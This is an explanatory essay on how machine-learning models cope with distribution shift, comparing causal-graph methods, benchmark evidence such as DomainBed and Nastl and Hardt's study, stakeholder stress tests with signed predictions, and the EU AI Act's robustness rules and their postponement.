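Some disagreements about a graph are harmless. In the invented hospital, one expert might say that the department influences pneumonia. Another might reverse the arrow, saying that doctors send patients with pneumonia to the ward. The surgery estimator has the same formula in both cases.

A missing arrow can do more damage. Suppose ward patients lie down during the X-ray, which makes shadows harder to see, but the graph has no arrow from department to image. How often a shadow appears on portable images then depends on which department uses the portable scanner. P(Z | Y, X) therefore changes with the policy, even though the model was supposed to withstand changes in it, and the developer gets no warning.

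Developers often have to guess the causal graph. When Subbaswamy and colleagues used surgery to predict bicycle rentals, they did not know the true graph, so they hypothesized one in which the season changes how the weather arises. Surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests. A rival method that relies on conditioning did poorly, which they took as some support for their graph, though properly checking a declared graph is harder than comparing two methods' errors.

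The list of shifts can also be incomplete even when the graph is right. Suppose the invented hospital's developer lists only the choice of scanner, and a new hospital has 80% of its patients on the ward. Its overall rate of pneumonia is then 52% instead of 40%. For a portable image with a shadow, the model still predicts a 61% risk of pneumonia, but the same formula gives 72% with the new rate. If the developer had also listed the overall rate as liable to change, the model would have predicted 70% at every hospital. So the developer's list can change a patient's predicted risk even when the image, training data and graph stay the same.

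Some shifts are very hard to foresee. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when sudden demand for household supplies caused the algorithms behind Amazon's supply chain to fail. A developer who drew a graph the year before might well have treated shoppers' habits as stable. Declaring the shifts makes it easier to see afterwards what the developer left out but does not prevent such a failure.

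A developer who is unsure could declare every mechanism mutable, but then little or no stable information may remain. Kostin and colleagues propose a less drastic answer, which they illustrate with skin cancer. Two groups of features describe its causes and two describe its symptoms. One group of symptoms looks different in patients with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether the other does too. If the second group does not vary with skin tone, a model that uses it along with the causes is invariant and more accurate than one that uses the causes alone. Otherwise, only the causes are safe to use.

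Their method allows for both possibilities. The developer lists the graphs and shifts that might be right, works out the largest invariant set of features for each, and trains one model per set on the plentiful data from the old environment. The method then uses a small number of labeled cases from the new environment to narrow down these candidates. It first discards those that do clearly worse than a model trained on the new cases alone. It then combines the remaining candidates, removes those that differ too much from the combination, and repeats these two steps until no more are removed.

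Kostin and colleagues prove when this can work for linear regression. If the errors of two candidates differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ labeled cases, so halving the difference about doubles the number needed. With far fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the better candidate on the list. The list can also be long. With d features and hidden common causes, as many as 2^(d/4) sets (1,024 for 40 features) can qualify even when the developer knows the graph and the shifts.

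This is a good answer for a hospital that can label some of its own X-rays before relying on a model. But it gives up part of the original aim of protecting a model before anyone had data from the new environment.

### Bounding the error when the graph is not enough

Even a correct graph may not determine how well a model will perform in a new environment. For such cases, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compute the largest error consistent with the data and the graph.

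In one example, an input X and a label Y are both yes-or-no variables with a hidden common cause. The researchers have data from two environments. A third, new environment shares the mechanism of Y with the first and the mechanism of X with the second. A rule that predicts that Y is the opposite of X is wrong in about 11% of cases in the first environment and 6% in the second.

The data cover both of the new environment's mechanisms but do not show how the hidden influences on X and Y combine, so they do not determine the rule's error there. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) confirms that an exact answer is impossible in this case. For each value of X, the data and the graph allow a range of probabilities for Y, and each probability in that range is produced by some causal model compatible with both.

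The bound comes from a search over causal models:

1. Describe every environment by its hidden influences. Because X and Y are yes-or-no variables, Y can respond to X in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model therefore needs only the probability of each response together with each value of X.
2. Keep only the models that reproduce the training data and share the mechanisms that the selection diagram declares shared.
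3. Among these, find the model of the new environment in which the rule makes the most errors.

In the example, the worst-case error is about 18%, and no other rule has a lower one. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network and reuse that network in every environment that shares the mechanism. They also use the search to train models. An algorithm finds the worst possible environment for the current model, generates data from it, retrains the model on data from all the bad environments found so far, and repeats.

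A second example shows why a graph can be more useful than a rule that keeps only the causes of the label. The label Y has ten direct causes. A feature W shares a hidden cause with Y and has an unstable mechanism. Another feature, Z, is mostly an effect of Y and has a stable mechanism.

| Features the rule uses | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Error in the new environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
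| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule that uses W looks best on the training data, but the search found a possible environment where its error is 90%. The training algorithm chose the rule that uses only Z, which has an estimated worst-case error of 5%. A rule that used only causes of the label would have had an error of 20%. The model can rely on Z, an effect of the label, because the developer declared that the mechanism of Z is stable.

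Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the search to Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, after declaring that the link between color and label might change. A network trained to minimize average loss had a worst-case error of about 95%, and one trained with invariant risk minimization had 65%. Their own training algorithm reached about 25%, the lowest possible. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their method received the diagram.

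The 25% therefore partly measures how useful the declaration was. The bound covers every possibility that the diagram leaves open, but not mistakes in the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues leave partly known graphs to future work.

### Images and text without named variables

A causal graph needs named variables. Hospital records have them, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels. In the X-ray graph above, style is a separate variable, and the surgery estimator works only if someone has recorded the style of each image. The pneumonia detector studied by Zech and colleagues received only pixels, with the metal token and the lungs in the same picture. The hierarchy covers only methods that work directly on observed variables, not those that learn their own features. Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that the need for a graph restricts their approach to a narrow class of problems, and that text and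 images are hard to reason about causally.

This is the most serious practical limit on the view, because many current AI systems work on text and images. Two recent papers try to reduce it. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) uses *causal abstractions*, which are maps from a detailed causal model to a simpler one. It evaluates a map by its worst error over a set of possible new populations. The method assumes that the real new population lies inside this set, which is centered on the population that supplied the data.

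*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) works with a pretrained network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers. It assumes that a hidden factor influences both the input and the label, and that environments differ only in how common each value of the factor is. The method first infers the hidden factor, a step that varies between environments, and then infers the label from the input and the factor, a step that stays the same. It creates plausible new environments by swapping the first step between existing ones, and trains the model for the worst of the new environments.

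A developer who uses this method does not have to name the token or the scanner, but still declares that the label's mechanism is the same everywhere. The developer cannot use images from the training hospitals to confirm this for a hospital that has supplied no images.

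## The view that measured performance should decide

A hospital that can test its model on patients from other hospitals may see no need for a causal graph. It can train the most accurate model possible on all its records, test the model at hospitals that supplied no training data, and keep whatever works best there. People who favor this approach drop a feature only if the model does better in new places without it.

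One argument for this view is that the alternatives rest on untestable assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that each specialised method assumes a different kind of invariance, and that average-loss training assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution. If nobody can confirm these assumptions beforehand, results from new environments are the best evidence available.

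Causal relations may also be less stable than the theory requires. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give the example that smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A developer who relies on class size because it is a cause would still apply the wrong relation when moving a model from one state to the other.

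Finally, a feature that doesn't affect the outcome can still help predict it in new places by standing in for an unrecorded cause. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, call such a feature a *proxy*. Suppose half of all households without savings receive food stamps, and no other households do. The share of households without savings is 20% in state A and 60% in state B. The data include overdraft fees but not savings. Of the households without savings, 95% pay overdraft fees, compared with 5% of other households. The fees have no effect on who gets food stamps.

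| Households | Receive food stamps in A | Receive food stamps in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10% | 30% |
| Paid a fee | 41% | 48% |
| Paid no fee | 1% | 4% |

A model trained in A without the fees predicts 10% for everyone, which is 20 points too low in B. If the model includes the fees, its predictions in B are 7 points too low for households that paid one and 3 points too low for the rest. Excluding the fees because they are not a cause would make the model less accurate in A and less stable.

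### DomainBed

*Domain generalization* is the field that trains models on several environments so that they work in a new one. By 2020 it had produced dozens of methods, but researchers had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of software and seven image datasets, to compare the methods under equal conditions. The version they published in 2021 pits average-loss training against 13 specialised methods, including invariant risk minimization. It works as follows:

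1. Hide one environment and train on the others. One dataset contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a network might train on the first three and face sketches in the test.
2. Try 20 random combinations of settings for each method.
3. Choose among the resulting models by one of three rules: accuracy on unused images from the training environments, accuracy on training environments left out in turn, or accuracy on the test environment itself.
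4. Hide each environment in turn, and repeat the whole study three times.

The experiments required training 58,000 models. Under the first rule, average-loss training got 66.6% of test images right on average. The best method, CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features similar across environments, got 67.5%, and invariant risk minimization got 65.4%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats average-loss training by more than one point. However, their table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead under the second rule, although they found no statistically significant improvement. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one added 3.7 points, more than any of the specialised methods.

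Part of the tie may come from the tuning. Most of the methods have settings at which they behave like average-loss training, as invariant risk minimization does at λ = 0, so the search could simply switch a method off. The results on Colored MNIST, the red and green digits, show how much depends on the rule for choosing a model. These are average accuracies with each environment as the test in turn:

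| Data used to choose the model | Average-loss training | Invariant risk minimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% |

The invariant method has a clear lead only when researchers choose its settings with data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid way to run a benchmark, because it uses data that are supposed to be unseen. Researchers can instead choose settings by accuracy on unused images from the training environments, but this can go wrong when a spurious feature reverses. If color predicts the label well in the training environments, a network that relies on color also scores well on the unused images, so it is selected. A developer cannot learn from measured performance that color is unreliable until someone supplies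 digits with different colors.

Later comparisons have mostly agreed with DomainBed. Qiao and Low, in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that specialised methods beat average-loss training across standard benchmarks. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL on two of the DomainBed datasets. CORAL scored 67.3% on pictures of everyday objects, against 67.1% for average-loss training. On photos from wildlife cameras, CORAL scored 41.6% against 49.0%.

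The exceptions tend to involve spurious correlations that change sharply between training and test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data. Specialised methods gained a significant advantage only when the correlation was extreme and flipped in the test environment, where average-loss training did worse than chance. Even then, they remained far behind a model trained on data without the added correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical account consistent with this result, in which simple spurious signals that shift strongly, such as color, favor specialised methods, while the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed do not. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization's lead over average-loss training also shrank with more data, from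 three points with 500 training images to one point with 2,000.

Networks have also changed since 2020, and many are now pretrained on images from across the web. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that recent benchmark gains may come from this pretraining rather than from better methods. To separate the two effects, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test environments at once.

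### Causal features against all features

DomainBed compares training methods on images. Nastl and Hardt used tables of personal data to ask a more direct question, whether a model generalizes better if it uses only the causes of the label. They collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. They then sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice.

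A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The *arguably causal* group also included features that affect the label but may be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the label. For five tasks, the researchers also identified *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the label.

In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. High blood pressure and strokes are anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely. The strict standard left few features in many tasks:

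| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models with many kinds of algorithm for the main comparison, and chose the best by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in the training environments and in the new one, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features came second and the causal features last. In seven tasks, a model with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

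Accuracy often dropped more between environments with the causal features, significantly so in seven tasks, so a smaller drop usually can't justify their lower accuracy. They had the smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everyone the same answer, which a rule could do without using any features.

The most surprising result was that adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks, even though models that used the anti-causal features alone did very badly there in two of the tasks.

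Reddy and colleagues have since published accuracies for the same three groups of features. The figures below are for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

| Features | Trees, training environments | Trees, new environment | Network, training environments | Network, new environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
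| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Most of the gain comes from moving beyond the strict causal group. The remaining features add little for the trees and slightly hurt the network in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt likewise found that in 15 of 16 tasks, the drop in performance between environments was indistinguishable between models using all features and those using only the arguably causal ones. Their study is therefore strong evidence against keeping only the surest causes, but weaker evidence for adding features with no plausible effect on the label.

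Since any sorting of this kind contains mistakes, Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models to check whether mistakes could explain the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random sets of features for every task. Almost no set did significantly better in the new environment than all the features together. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions do not support the causal view.

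In the eight tasks with enough data from different environments, invariant risk minimization and similar automated methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, a conservative procedure from Peters and colleagues, returned features in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt ran it.

Their suggested explanation is that if a new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, a rule that gives the best answer for each kind is the best rule in both places. With enough features and data, an ordinary model comes close to that rule. This works as long as the right answer for each kind of person stays the same.

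### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features Nastl and Hardt called causal did not behave as causes should under the theory. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, three of the tasks where the causal features did worst. Several causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relations to the label, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable relations unavailable to the causal model.

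A cause can look unstable when something unrecorded influences both it and the label. Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to such hidden factors. In one of their simulations, the label rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that the label falls as the feature rises. Training with invariant risk minimization produces the same error. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor improves predictions in new environments, as adding overdraft fees did in the food-stamp example.

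Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal model wins. The label is

$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. The number s is 1 in the training data. If it is still 1 in the test data, the model with all the features does better, but if it becomes −1, the causal model does.

An example with a single non-causal feature shows the size of the effect. Let a and b equal 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, the model with all the features predicts x + r and has a mean squared error of 1, while the causal model predicts x and has an error of 2. When s becomes −1, the first model's error rises to 5, while the causal model's stays at 2.

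This reply explains the result but does not justify the advice to use only causes. Nastl and Hardt carefully searched the research on each task, and a developer who did the same would probably have chosen similar features and got similarly poor models. Nastl and Hardt say their findings contradict the idea that data of this kind meet the assumptions of causal theory, not the theory itself. The two sides still disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Nastl and Hardt want supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

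Kostin and colleagues narrow down where such datasets might be found. They think average-loss training often does better because invariant features are hard to identify and may predict poorly in a particular place. In their linear models, causal knowledge helps most after large shifts, because the candidate feature sets then differ more in error, which makes a good one easier to pick. In favorable conditions, this knowledge reduces the number of labeled cases needed from the new environment from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate. With 40 features and ε = 0.01, that means roughly 40 cases instead of 4,000, ignoring constant factors.

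### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in new ones. Many researchers have taken this pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, to mean that spurious features seldom do much harm. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that the benchmarks lack the shifts that would make spurious features harmful.

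Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the X-rays it was trained on showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will do well at any test hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs already have one, but it will miss undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need the model.

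According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can expose this kind of reliance only if the link between the spurious feature and the label reverses or becomes much weaker outside the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears under such conditions. They checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, another widely used collection, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed in their preprint that only one of their seven datasets, Colored MNIST, changes how the image relates to the label. In the other six, the images change but the correct label for each image probably does not.

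However, a benchmark may lack harmful shifts because they are rare in the world. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that harm exists within the usual test sets and that averaging conceals it. They train hundreds or thousands of models on a dataset and record which test images each model gets right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a large group of test images on which the models that did best in training do worst.

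Over all the test photos from one wildlife camera, the correlation between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in the test was 0.89, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a group of up to 1,000 of those photos, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. This group included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the other photos looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the center of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a group of 55,000. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung.

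A search like this could find chance patterns, so the researchers chose the images using some models and confirmed the pattern on others. Randomly chosen images showed a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the groups are not just hard cases. The groups varied widely in size. In the dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest had only 250 of 3,929 images. An independent study, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), had already found the same reversal in tissue slides from different hospitals.

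These results weaken the claim that spurious features are harmless in practice, but they do not show that specialised methods would fix the problem, because a model can fail on infrared photos however its developer trained it. The results also show that how accuracy is averaged affects the conclusion. A hospital that judges models by mean accuracy could pick one that is better for most patients but worse for a group it never examined separately.

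### Choosing the benchmark chooses the shift set

Benchmark designers disagree about which shifts to include. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where new kinds of images appear, from *correlation shift*, where the link between a spurious feature and the label changes. Photos and sketches differ mainly by diversity shift, and the environments of Colored MNIST mainly by correlation shift. *NICO++* (2023) presents its dataset as superior partly because the relation between image and label changes so little across environments. One argument for this is that no model can be right everywhere if the same picture has different correct labels in different places. By contrast, *Spawrious* (2023) argues that most benchmarks fail to reverse the spurious correlations in their training data, and introduces one that does.

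Either choice can settle in advance which model wins. In the worked example with x and r, suppose the non-causal relation reverses in a share p of a benchmark's test environments. The model with all the features has an average error of 1 + 4p, and the causal model has an average error of 2, so the causal model wins if the relation reverses in more than a quarter of the environments. That share may be near zero if someone assembles the benchmark from ordinary hospitals and near one if they look for reversals. Two people can therefore measure both models perfectly and recommend different ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this limit when they call the relevance of their setting "a subjective matter".

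The results from DomainBed and from Nastl and Hardt are therefore good evidence about the shifts in their datasets. A lender who expects next year's applicants to differ from this year's in much the same way has little reason to discard features. The results are much weaker evidence about shifts that those datasets do not contain. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change many relations at once, but data from such an event exist only after it has happened.

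For some shifts, collecting data from more places does not help. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would pass a test at any number of hospitals that send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Nastl and Hardt themselves say that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals. A test would reveal the rule's error only if the data included asthmatic patients who went without that care, and someone would have to know to look for them.

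## The view that affected people and public authorities should decide

People around an AI system often know about conditions that its developer has never seen, which is one reason to let them choose the shifts it must stay invariant to. A doctor who admitted asthmatic patients in the 1990s could have told the pneumonia project's researchers why so many of them survived, and a nurse at one of the Thai eye clinics would have known that the staff used eye drops inconsistently.

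Another reason is that developers may lose little from some errors. In the invented example of hospitals A, B and C, only one image in a hundred comes from C, so a developer who sells to all three loses little by serving C badly, even though C's patients suffer all the resulting harm.

The main argument for this view is that whoever chooses which shifts a model must handle also chooses which patients get the wrong diagnosis, because requiring the model to work at one hospital can make it less accurate at another. Supporters think the people who bear these errors, or public bodies that answer to them, have a better claim to make that choice than a company does, even if the company is well informed and well meaning.

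### Stress tests from every party

Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Meta AI turn this view into a procedure in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022). Like the DomainBed study, which Lopez-Paz co-wrote, the procedure tests a model in new environments, but it lets outsiders supply them.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues developed this view because they thought disputes about fairness focused too much on formulas. One such dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. Lopez-Paz and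 colleagues complain that the two sides hardly discussed which defendants to measure. That choice matters because a program that met either standard in one Florida county could fail it in another state.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Each party collects a *stress test*, a set of examples that reflects its interests. The party can be a group of activists, a journalist, an expert witness, the company's own ethics team or a single person.
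2. The description of the test states a measure, usually accuracy, and a pass mark.
3. The provider runs the model on every test and returns the results with its signed predictions.
4. The parties discuss the failures. They may ask for better training data or a narrower use, or question whether a machine should do the task at all.

A system that passes those tests counts as fair only with respect to them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore want every claim of fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

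The three invented hospitals show why both halves of the question matter. Suppose each hospital submits a random sample of its patients and sets a pass mark of 90%. C's patients add a test that contains only people with pneumonia. The table shows how many patients three rules diagnose correctly:

| The rule diagnoses pneumonia if there is | A, all patients | B, all patients | C, all patients | C, patients with pneumonia |
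| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shadow | 97% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| A token on the left | 95% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| A shadow and a token on the left | 99.5% | 96% | 95% | 50% |

The last rule passes all three hospitals' tests but misses half of the pneumonia patients at hospital C, because technicians there place the token without regard to the diagnosis. The patients' own test reveals the failure, even if none of them knows about the token.

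A party can also use a stress test to challenge the labels. Courts often record whether police arrested someone again, which is different from whether that person committed another crime. A party with better records could test the program against actual reoffending. The tests don't require recording race or other sensitive attributes, and parties can retire the tests when social norms change.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that such tests are harder to cheat than a formula, especially if the provider cannot train on them. A party can keep its examples secret and tell the provider only whether the model passed, but this makes mistakes harder to fix because engineers cannot see them.

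### Signed predictions

A provider accused of unfairness could quietly replace its model and deny that the old one made the decision. To prevent this, Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose digital signatures based on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The scheme works as follows:

1. The provider calculates a hash of the model, and can mix in secret random numbers for extra security.
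2. From this hash it generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes.
3. For each case, it calculates hashes of the input and the prediction and encrypts them with the private key. The result is the signature.
4. The person who receives the prediction decrypts the signature with the public key and checks that it matches the input and the prediction.

A bank that signed a refusal in this way could not later claim that its model had approved the loan. But the signature alone does not prove which model made the decision. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate the keys from one model and use them to sign another model's predictions. They suggest that independent researchers repeat both steps under oath and keep the model confidential. Repeating the steps is difficult if the system's answers are partly random or depend on outside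 data that keep changing.

### Tests that no model can pass together

Different parties can make demands that no single model can meet at once. Suppose hospital B requires a model to be right about at least 90% of its patients, while C's patients require it to find at least 90% of the pneumonia cases among them. These demands conflict over patients with a shadow and a token on the right. A rule must diagnose pneumonia in at least 80% of these patients to pass C's test, but in at most about 55% to pass B's, so no rule that uses only the shadow and the token can pass both.

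Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect such conflicts and deliberately avoid combining the results into one score. They want the provider to publish each result separately so that the parties can discuss them. Discussion could help in this case, because a rule that is also given the hospital where the image was taken could use the shadow alone at C and both clues at B, and it would pass every test. If the parties still disagree, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Lopez-Paz and colleagues don't say who, so in practice the provider decides unless a public authority steps in.

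The conflict also depends on the pass mark. If the mark were 87%, one rule could pass both tests by diagnosing pneumonia in a random three-quarters of the difficult cases. So whoever sets the mark decides whether B's and C's patients are in conflict. Lopez-Paz and colleagues want the mark set in advance but do not say who should set it.

A party that sets its own pass mark can demand perfection. A pass mark of 90% on 100 images allows ten mistakes, but if the party submits each image as a separate test, no mistakes are allowed. Lopez-Paz and colleagues defend single-example tests for mistakes so serious that a good average doesn't make up for them, such as giving a person a non-human label. Their argument is convincing for those mistakes, but no model can diagnose pneumonia without error, so single-image tests would let any party block every detector.

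### Unequal means and missing people

Building a good test takes a lot of data. A hospital can draw thousands of labeled images from its archive, while a patients' group may be able to collect only 20. If the pass mark is 90%, a model that classifies only 80% of such patients' images correctly would still pass a 20-image test about one time in five, but would pass a 200-image test less than one time in a thousand.

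Outsiders may also be unable to run their tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that people who query an online system indiscriminately may face legal consequences, and that loan applicants may be unable to query a bank's model. They hope that independent testing firms will emerge and that legislators will help. Such firms are a reasonable answer to the lack of expertise, but someone has to pay them, and a small group of patients can pay less than a large hospital.

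Some people do not know that they are affected. The collapsed-lung detector that relied on chest tubes failed undiagnosed patients, who could hardly have organized and submitted a test. Doctors, journalists or a company's ethics team can speak for such people, and a search method such as OODSelect can find badly served groups that nobody has named. But nobody is required to speak for them or to run such a search, which is a good argument for giving part of the decision to public authorities, since they have a duty to people without an advocate.

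Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow only real examples in stress tests, because a dishonest party could otherwise construct images to make a model pass or fail. This rule excludes shifts that have not happened yet, such as a new scanner. A patients' group could still demand that the model withstand such a shift, but it would have to support the demand with a causal argument instead of a test.

Another way to involve affected people is to let them decide how to measure fairness. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets the parties assign weights to accuracy and eight measures of fairness. One measure might compare similar individuals, while another compares the averages of whole groups. On four datasets covering income, reoffending, credit and health care, different weights led to different trade-offs between the measures. This helps parties who disagree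 about what fairness means. But choosing the weights doesn't replace choosing the test conditions, because the parties are negotiating over data that someone else has collected. If the data contain no patients from hospital C, no set of weights will show how the model treats them.

### What the EU AI Act leaves to the provider

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest accuracy and robustness requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. These requirements depend on a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider therefore sets the first limit on which shifts the system must handle. If its instructions limit a pneumonia detector to adults and fixed scanners, children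 and portable scanners fall outside the intended purpose.

Article 9 also requires the provider to assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. If the staff of a busy ward are likely to use the detector on portable images, the provider has to consider what could go wrong. But it does not always have to make the model work on those images, because it may be able to reduce the risk with technical controls or warnings.

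Article 10 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of use. A provider that offers its detector to Portuguese hospitals cannot assume that images from Germany are adequate. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet the requirement about its setting if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

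The rule on robustness is less specific. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its lifetime. The Commission, the EU's executive, must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article sets no pass mark. Article 9 requires the provider to test its system against predefined measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. These resemble the preset pass mark in a stress test, except that the provider sets them.

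For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also checks its own compliance, but biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own sector's procedures, which often involve such a body.

Affected people have only a small formal role. Under the Act's preamble, providers should involve outside stakeholders in choosing safety measures "when relevant". An Advisory Forum also advises the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. Outside groups can use the Forum to advise on general policy, but they cannot use it to add a test for a particular system.

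### Late rules and missing standards

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The law's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were late. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, calls the law a rollback of safeguards before they apply.

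The same law clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Moving the system to hospitals with different scanners or patients does not end this exemption. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

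More detailed requirements are supposed to come from *harmonized standards*, technical documents that two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, reports that the organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard was ready, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers how a provider manages quality internally. This standard therefore leaves the technical meaning of "appropriate" robustness to the others.

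Attempts to speed up the work may make it harder for outsiders to take part. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

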